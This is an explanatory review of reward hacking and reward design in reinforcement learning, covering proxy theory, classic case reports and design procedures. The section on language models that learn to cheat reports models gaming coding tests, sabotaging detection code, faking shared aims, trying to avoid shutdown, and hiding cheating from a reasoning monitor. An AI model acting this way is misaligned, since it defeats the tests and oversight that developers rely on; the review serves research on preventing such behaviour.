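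### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that ignores harmless reversals. It starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that are positively correlated with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. An agent is reward hacking if optimising the proxy makes its true return lower than the reference policy's. Training a chess program with a draw value of 0.499 instead of 0.5 makes the rewards hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but by this one the program is reward hacking only if it ends up weaker than the reference policy.

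The definition leads to a guarantee for policies that stay close to the reference. Rescale both rewards so that, in the situations the reference policy encounters, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The agent can raise its proxy reward by seeking out situations with a large error. But it can raise the average error by at most √χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much its visits differ from the reference policy's. Rearranging gives

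true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 1. If χ² is 0.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.72. If χ² is 4, it may have fallen by as much as 0.25.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising changes in how often the agent visits each situation instead, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. For example, a car that brakes slightly more often on a ramp may never reach the highway. In their experiments, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

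Another approach corrects the proxy with human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. For learned rewards, the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models and using their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If three models score an answer 5, 1 and 0, a cautious designer might use only the lowest score, 0. Neth warns that several proxies can still all miss the same thing.

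### Language models that learn to cheat

The experiments so far measured how much reward the agent lost on the task it was trained for. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on its training tasks can also change how a language model behaves elsewhere. Through extra training documents or instructions in the prompt, they taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program with a success signal before any test could fail. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating.

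The model learned to cheat at programming and also began to behave worse on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the team asked for help with code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent.

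Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training reduced it. When MacDiarmid's team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The effect of rewarding cheating therefore depended heavily on whether the instructions allowed it. The team had chosen vulnerable tasks and described the tricks to the model in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models discover such tricks by themselves.

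In a related 2025 experiment, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, without using reinforcement learning. After this training, GPT-4.1 tried to avoid being shut down in some tests. Examples of cheating can therefore be enough to cause wider misbehaviour, even without a reward.

Adding a penalty for cheating to the reward can backfire. In another 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model over-optimised the monitor's judgement, which was only a proxy for whether the model cheated. It kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

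### Is misspecification inevitable?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that hacking is possible, but not that it is likely, for every proxy that isn't equivalent to the true objective. In about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, the true return never fell. It also never fell as networks grew in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases. These proportions don't carry over to real systems, because Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards and Pan and colleagues used deliberately flawed ones. Together, though, the results show that not every imperfect proxy eventually makes things worse.

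The evidence that designers can contain hacking is also fairly good, but each method needs information that may be hard to get. Early stopping needs a limit on the proxy's error, and Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee needs a decent reference policy and an estimate of the correlation. Better reward models need more data and only delay over-optimisation. The argument that hacking is inevitable is therefore strongest where nobody can measure the true objective, as with community well-being.

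Board games are at the other extreme, because the rules define the result. A designer who wants the best tournament score can use that score as the reward. A program may still learn badly from it, but there is no proxy to hack. The reward becomes misspecified when the designer adds something such as a bonus for captures, a large step penalty or clipping that changes the value of a draw. Even then, the true objective is easy to measure. The designer can play test matches under tournament scoring throughout training and stop when the results get worse, even if the training reward is still rising.

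## Case reports of agents that exploited their rewards

The best-known examples of reward hacking were accidents, unlike the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues built on purpose. One well-documented accident is enough to show that a failure can happen, and if the report gives the reward, readers can work out how it happened. But several of these stories have changed in the retelling, sometimes in ways that change the lesson.

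### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing stage in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent's only reward was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

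In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the passage from their paper that describes this.

If the reward is 1 for each metre of approach, a bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 per loop, because it gets 60 metres closer to the goal on one half and isn't penalised for moving 60 metres further away on the other. If the reward is instead potential-based, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential, and there is no discounting, the second half gives a reward of -60 and the whole loop earns nothing.

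Klassen's own example adds a reward for arriving. Four states lie in a row, every step between them costs 1, and stepping from the last state to the goal gives 100. The designer wants to encourage steps towards the goal with a bonus of 3:

| Guidance | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for a step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 forward, −3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

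With the one-sided bonus, going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Each pair of steps forward and back before that adds 1, so the agent can always earn more by arriving later. With the potential-based version, a detour lowers the total reward by as much as it would without guidance.

With a discount factor below 1, potential-based shaping rewards don't cancel exactly around a loop. If a loop takes 100 steps, γ is 0.999 and the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, one loop earns about 95 in discounted reward. But circling forever earns a total of 1,000 from the shaping, the same as riding to the goal, so the difference between them comes only from the reward for reaching the goal.

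Circling may not have been the best policy even under the faulty reward. If the reward is 1 per metre of approach, a straight ride earns 1 for each metre ridden, while a circle earns only 60 for every 188 metres, or about 0.32 per metre. Circling earns more in total only after more than 3 kilometres of riding. With discounting, and ignoring any reward for arriving, it is better only if the effective horizon is longer than about 2.6 kilometres of riding. The agent may have been stuck in a habit that its reward did not discourage. These figures depend on the assumed reward, and Randløv and Alstrøm claimed only that their reward function rewarded circling.

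*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells the story in more definite terms, with the bicycle earning infinite reward by riding in small circles near the goal. The actual circles were 40 to 100 metres across and surrounded the start, and the total reward is infinite only without discounting.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar provide better evidence about the mechanism, because they gave their grid-crossing agents the same kind of one-sided bonus and changed nothing else. In episodes that ran out of time, the agent collected about 11 in bonuses, while the task's own reward never exceeded 1. The same distance signal in potential form gave about 2 to 2.5. At the end of training, the agents with the one-sided bonus went round in loops in almost every test episode. They died in lava in 8 per cent of early episodes, compared with 23 per cent for agents without a bonus, so a designer who looked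 only at safety would have thought the bonus was working.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that are not differences of potentials. In one case, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

### A boat that never finished the race

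In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained with this score as its reward. The team assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. No boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

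The score was a misspecified proxy because circling earned more points than finishing. Circling kept earning points because the targets reappeared. If each target had counted only once, a second lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing.

A bonus for finishing would still have left the agent a reason to circle. If the agent could finish with a typical human score, a bonus of just over a fifth of that score would have made finishing better than circling for the whole game, ignoring discounting. But circling for most of the game and finishing at the last moment would have been better still. A reward for finishing position would express the goal properly, though an untrained agent would rarely earn it. Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge some of the episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. They concede that an inferred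 reward could also be wrong. For example, many racing games barely penalize leaving the road, which would be a bad lesson to carry over to a setting with higher stakes.

DeepMind (2020) later presented the case as reward shaping that went wrong, in which rewarding the agent for hitting targets changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, however, the team used the game's existing score, which its makers had designed to entertain people, rather than adding a bonus to a sound reward. A designer who checks only their own bonuses would miss this mistake.

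Other retellings contain smaller errors. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes an agent that cheated on a racetrack by repeatedly crashing into obstacles, but the agent earned its points from targets, and the crashes were a side effect. The AI Incident Database classifies the timing as "post-deployment", although OpenAI was running an experiment and had not deployed the agent.

### A program that paused Tetris

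People often cite Tom Murphy's Tetris player alongside these agents, but it didn't use reinforcement learning, and nobody wrote its objective by hand. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs for playing Nintendo games. One takes a short recording of a person playing and infers what counts as progress from changes in the console's memory. It represents progress with lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words, so a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. In a platform game, the level might come first and the position within the level second.

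The other program tries sequences of button presses in an emulator, which can return to an earlier moment, and keeps the sequences that make the most progress. The method worked on several games, including Super Mario Bros., but Murphy called some other results "hilariously bad". In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces until the next one was about to end the game, then pressed pause and left it paused.

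The same thing can happen with an ordinary reward. Suppose the designer lets an agent pause the game indefinitely and gives it −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. When a loss is one move away, playing on is worth −1, and pausing forever is worth 0 because the game never ends. Discounting doesn't change this choice, since 0 stays 0.

The simplest remedy is to remove the pause button from the agent's actions. A limit on playing time also works if the designer scores an unfinished game as a loss. A step penalty is riskier because it may give the agent a reason to lose sooner. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of c per step makes pausing forever worth −100c, so once c is above 0.01, losing becomes the better choice and the agent stops pausing.

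### Ending the episode early

An agent can also do the opposite of the Tetris player and end its episodes early to escape a step penalty. This can increase its total reward because it avoids the penalties for the remaining steps. However, good case reports are scarcer than warnings about the problem, and some apparent examples may have other causes.

A hobbyist writing on CodeProject, a site for programmers, wanted a simulated robot to run to a target in a new place. The agents learned to throw themselves backwards from the starting line, which ended the episode. The author doesn't blame a step penalty, although the behavior looks like an escape from one. The author fixed the problem by changing the target's position in two parts of the program instead of one and moving the starting point, but never found the code that was ending the episodes.

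The dive could have increased the robot's total reward in at least two ways. It might have avoided later penalties, or the leap itself might have earned a reward for movement before the episode ended. Retraining the robot with any step penalty set to zero would help to distinguish these explanations, because if it still dived, the penalty wasn't the reason.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment is a stronger example of a reward that encourages early endings, though it involves no step penalty. Shaping gave agents an immediate bonus for stepping into lava. With the smaller of two viewing windows, 19 per cent of early training episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 58 per cent with the straight-line potential. The researchers had predicted an increase from the formula, and only the reward differed between the two groups, so the cause is much clearer than in the hobbyist's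 report.

### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains the best-known collection of cases in which agents exploited their rewards. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she defines specification gaming as finding a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem the designer intended. The collection covers reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by repeated variation and selection. She includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor.

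Krakovna started by combining lists by Gwern, Lehman, Olsson, Irpan and others, and she accepts more cases from the public through an online form. An undated copy of her spreadsheet has 74 lines including the headings, so it holds at most about 70 cases, though the live version may be longer. The evidence ranges in quality from published experiments to single anecdotes. In one of these anecdotes, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wanted it to stop bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards, as it had no bumper sensors on the back.

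Before training, a designer can use the collection to look for loopholes, such as whether the agent could repeat a rewarded event, avoid ever finishing, or defeat a sensor. The designer can't use it to estimate how likely any of these is, because people submit clear and entertaining failures, nobody submits the runs in which the reward worked, and nobody has counted the total number of runs.

Estimating a failure rate requires counting every run, including those where nothing notable happened. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this for the one-sided bonus, and all 20 of their runs failed. If the runs are independent, a failure rate below 86 per cent would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. The estimate applies only to their two small tasks and one algorithm, but anecdotes like the bicycle case can't provide a rate at all. By the same calculation, a designer who sees no failures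 in 20 runs can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

### Language models that pursue the score

Since late 2024, many reports have described language models that pursued a test's score instead of its task. *Reward Hacking*, an online overview, summarises several from 2025. In one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model eventually gamed its reward in every run. Others come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company describes how it tested its models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed an elevated tendency to game its reward, and Claude 4 produced solutions that technically passed but subverted the task.

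These reports are better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, because testers who run a fixed set of tasks know how many attempts they made. A developer also has little reason to invent such a flaw in its own product. But "every run" covers only METR's own runs, on tasks it chose. Reports on a handful of language models can't establish the overview's much broader claim that reward hacking is already happening across "virtually all AI systems", and most systems trained by reinforcement learning never get a system card.

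Researchers have begun to compare rates of exploitation under controlled conditions. In one set of tests, reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit their instructions substantially more often, while a larger budget for that training had only a weak further effect. Countermeasures applied at run time reduced the exploits without eliminating them.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The team found it harder than expected to get models to hack their rewards through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise reward hacking from one problem to another. When they instead trained models directly on examples of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily than Qwen 3 did. The rate of reward hacking in one family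 of models may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when the problems and exploits are the same.

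## How practitioners design rewards, and a procedure for games

Most designers write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*). According to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 89 per cent also considered their rewards suboptimal.

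### What trial and error produces

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

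They first trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing only the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. With one reward, agents scored more than seven times as high at γ = 0.8 as at 0.99.

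Then 30 people with research or course experience in the field, more than half of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them (53 per cent) submitted a reward that failed to express the task, because its best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. The available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97 per cent of the participants added hints.

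The main cause was that 83 per cent chose the numbers by asking how good each state was, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, even a successful trip earns only about 2.7 on the way there, 10 while the agent eats until it gets thirsty again, and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.17 per step even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time.

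Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted their reward to one algorithm or its settings. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. A participant counted as overfitting if another reward they had tried beat their final choice by 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant who overfitted had rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with a version of DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

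This test is fairly lenient, because 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only 4 steps out of 200 per episode, and each discarded reward had three chances to win. The finding that half the rewards failed to express the task is stronger, because it compares the best policies directly. Both results come from a single toy task.

### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks for a reward and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

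| Problem to look for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Hints mixed into the reward without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 papers used hints, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Two drives ranked in the wrong order | 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance for risk | 9 of 9 |
| A loophole the agent can learn | No catastrophic case, but one car clung to the centre of the track |
| A desired outcome left out | No count |
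| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of the 8 whose designers described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The second check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation.

The third check uses the continuity axiom to calculate how much risk a reward allows. Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance of success p satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is 5/6. The reward therefore allows one crash for every five successful drives. If the destination is 10 kilometres away and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. Under each of the nine rewards, driving scores at least as well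 as staying parked even at the crash rate roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also calculated returns without discounting, but nearly all the papers discounted in training, so the trained agents may have faced somewhat different trade-offs.

A designer can't always fix such a reward by raising the penalty for crashing, because an agent that still drives badly may then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the agent improves.

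### Comparing a person's ranking with the reward's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the second check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the reward ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

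where P is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward treats as equal, and Y those that only the person does. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

With the driving returns above, a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. If the two rankings match on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient weights all disagreements equally, so a value of 0.67 doesn't show that this one involves crashing on 10 per cent of drives.

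Muslimani and colleagues proved that multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. They proved the same for adding potential-based hints, if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own score, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a person makes mistakes in the ranking. In this task, coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely tracked those based on 1,200.

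Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In a second study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 other practitioners tune eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. Only five people worked without the coefficient, and one nearly perfect reward and four useless ones would give that group's standard error of 20 points. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, so the team then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly.

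### Rewards written by language models

Eureka automates trial and error. GPT-4 reads the environment's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains agents on them and gives GPT-4 the best function, along with statistics on how each part of that reward changed during training. It repeats this for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and reported that it outperformed rewards written by experts on 83 per cent of them. This figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. Eureka also chose among its rewards using the same score that decided the comparison, and had five runs of up to 80 candidates each. However, the training settings favoured the experts because they had been tuned for the experts'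 rewards.

Later work looked more closely at how such code fails. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that first attempts often contain syntax errors or refer to variables that don't exist, so its method filters candidates before training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found two common faults in code that does run. Some rewards give the agent far too many bonuses, and others use the environment's interface incorrectly. In a small grid task with lava, the first reward a model wrote lowered the success rate from 64 per cent to 38. Up to three rounds of revision raised it to only 54.

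Revision worked far better on a task with a key and a locked door, where agents succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without hints. Wang and colleagues guided the revisions with short training runs, flagging any reward that produced a high average return but a success rate below 20 per cent. But much of the gain came from giving the model a list of typical faults. When models were given the same list for their first attempt, revision had no significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models, after correction for multiple tests.

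*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods with equal training budgets and tested 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the agent from the point in training where its own reward peaked
- summarising the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see four earlier turns

Policies with good scores sometimes behaved badly. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that hopped backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

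*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can process images to check the agent's movements for such behaviour. In the comparison of six methods, this one was less consistent on the humanoid and patient-care tasks, possibly because video doesn't show quantities such as contact force.

Two other proposals start by clarifying what people want. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and their conversation produces a list of measurable objectives. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also begins with objectives, then selects a small set of measurements and fits their weights to stated preferences. A board game needs much less of this work because its rules define the result.

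### A procedure for a game with draws

Causeway is an invented game for two players on a 7-by-7 board. Each player has eight pieces, which can capture and retreat. A player wins by getting one of their pieces to the far side. The game is a draw if a position occurs three times, or if nobody has won after 80 moves, 40 by each player. Both draw rules end the game itself, so the program's input must include the number of moves played and any repetitions.

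Nobody has tested the following eight steps as a whole, but most have separate support:

| Step | Choice for Causeway | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank the outcomes | Quick win, slow win, draw, slow loss, quick loss | Custom |
| 2. Set the draw value | ½ | Proof that a value exists, custom for the number |
| 3. Check the constant sum | ½ + ½ = 1 | Proof |
| 4. Deal with time | γ = 1 and a tiny bonus for speed | Proof for its size, experiment for the need |
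| 5. Add hints if necessary | Potential-based, from the number of pieces | Proof of safety, experiment for usefulness |
| 6. Normalize | Clip only beyond ±2 | Proof by arithmetic, experiment for the need |
| 7. Compare rankings | A dozen games and gambles | Two small experiments |
| 8. Track results | Test matches against fixed opponents | Custom, supported by experiments |

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Steps 1 to 3 state the problem, so the designer shouldn't change them just because training goes badly. The designer can tune the settings in steps 4 to 6 by trial and error, within the limits given below.

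The designer of Causeway begins by ranking quick wins above slow ones, though a designer who doesn't care about speed can treat all wins as equal. The two kinds of draw rank equally. A quick win for one player is a quick loss for the other, so the opponent's ranking is the reverse.

To set the draw value d, the designer compares a guaranteed draw with a gamble between a win and a loss. The designer refuses the gamble at a 30 per cent chance of winning, accepts it at 70, refuses it at 45 and accepts it at 55. Further questions narrow this to 50 per cent, so d is ½ and the rewards can be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Knox and colleagues' third check goes the other way, from a reward to the gamble it implies. The preferences are the designer's, not the learning program's, a case that Bowling and colleagues also cover. If Causeway tournaments give half a point for a draw, a designer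 who arrives at a value other than ½ wants something besides tournament points.

Setting d to ½ for both players gives the game a constant sum. If the designer had chosen 0.4 for one player, the other would have needed 0.6 to keep the sum constant.

The move limit guarantees that every game ends, so γ can be 1. To favour quick wins, a small bonus is safer than a lower γ. If the game ends after T moves by both players, the winner gets

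1 + 0.0001 × (80 − T),

and the loser gets the negative of that. Every win still scores above every draw, and every draw above every loss. The bonus is always below 0.008, so the program will never give up more than 0.8 percentage points of winning chance to win sooner. The designer can leave the bonus out at first and add it if the program keeps postponing its wins until the limit, as Schmidt's program did in the opposition game. If so small a bonus has no effect, a separate estimate of the moves left, like Leela's, is a better remedy than a large bonus.

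If learning is too slow, the designer can add hints. The potential could be 0.05 times a player's lead in pieces, which is negative for a player who is behind, and 0 once the game is over, including at move 80. The hints can't change the best way to play, but they may not speed up learning, because material may be a poor guide in a race to the far side, just as straight-line distance was in the grid with lava. Both players start with eight pieces, so the hints must add up to zero over every game if they are counted from the opening position. The designer can check this by replaying a few hundred random games.

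Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 would keep the draw value at ½ but remove the bonus for speed. It would also distort the hints. If a player sacrifices two pieces and wins, the hints subtract 0.1 for the sacrifice and add it back on the last move, so the final reward is at least 1.1. Clipping reduces that to 1, which leaves a return of only 0.9, and the program learns to avoid winning sacrifices. A limit of ±2 never takes effect because no reward in Causeway exceeds 1.36. If the algorithm compares groups of games, the designer should also leave out the division by the standard deviation, which can give a lone draw as much credit as a lone win.

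The designer then ranks sample games by hand and compares this ranking with the one by return. Any draw value between 0 and 1 puts a draw between a win and a loss, so the sample must include gambles. Suppose the designer ranks six items in this order: a quick win, a slow win, a 60 per cent chance of winning, a draw, a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a loss. The gambles lose if they don't win, and all decisive games except the quick win take equally long. Four rewards give these coefficients:

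| Reward for win, draw, loss | Coefficient | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 with the bonus for speed | 1 | None |
| +1, 0, −1 | 0.97 | Treats quick and slow wins as equal |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.83 | Also prefers the 40 per cent gamble to a draw |
| 3, 1, 0 clipped to 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | Treats a draw as equal to a win |

The last reward has a fairly high coefficient despite its serious fault, so the designer should also look at every pair on which the rankings differ. It is best to calculate the returns from the rewards that reach the learning algorithm, after any clipping, because they may differ from those in the designer's table.

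To measure progress during self-play, the designer needs matches against fixed opponents, such as a simple hand-written program and some earlier versions of the network, with each side moving first equally often. The average return over both players doesn't measure progress, because without hints it is always 0.

A match of 200 games might end with 60 wins, 100 draws and 40 losses. The score is 55 per cent with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from an even match. The designer should record the three rates separately, because 10 wins, 180 draws and 10 losses give the same score as 100 wins and 100 losses. If nearly all games are drawn, the program may soon have little to learn from. If none are, it may be taking too many risks, or one side may have a large advantage. If the program's return against these opponents rises while its match score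 falls, the designer should look for the fault in the bonus, the hints or the clipping, because only these make the training reward differ from the result of the game.
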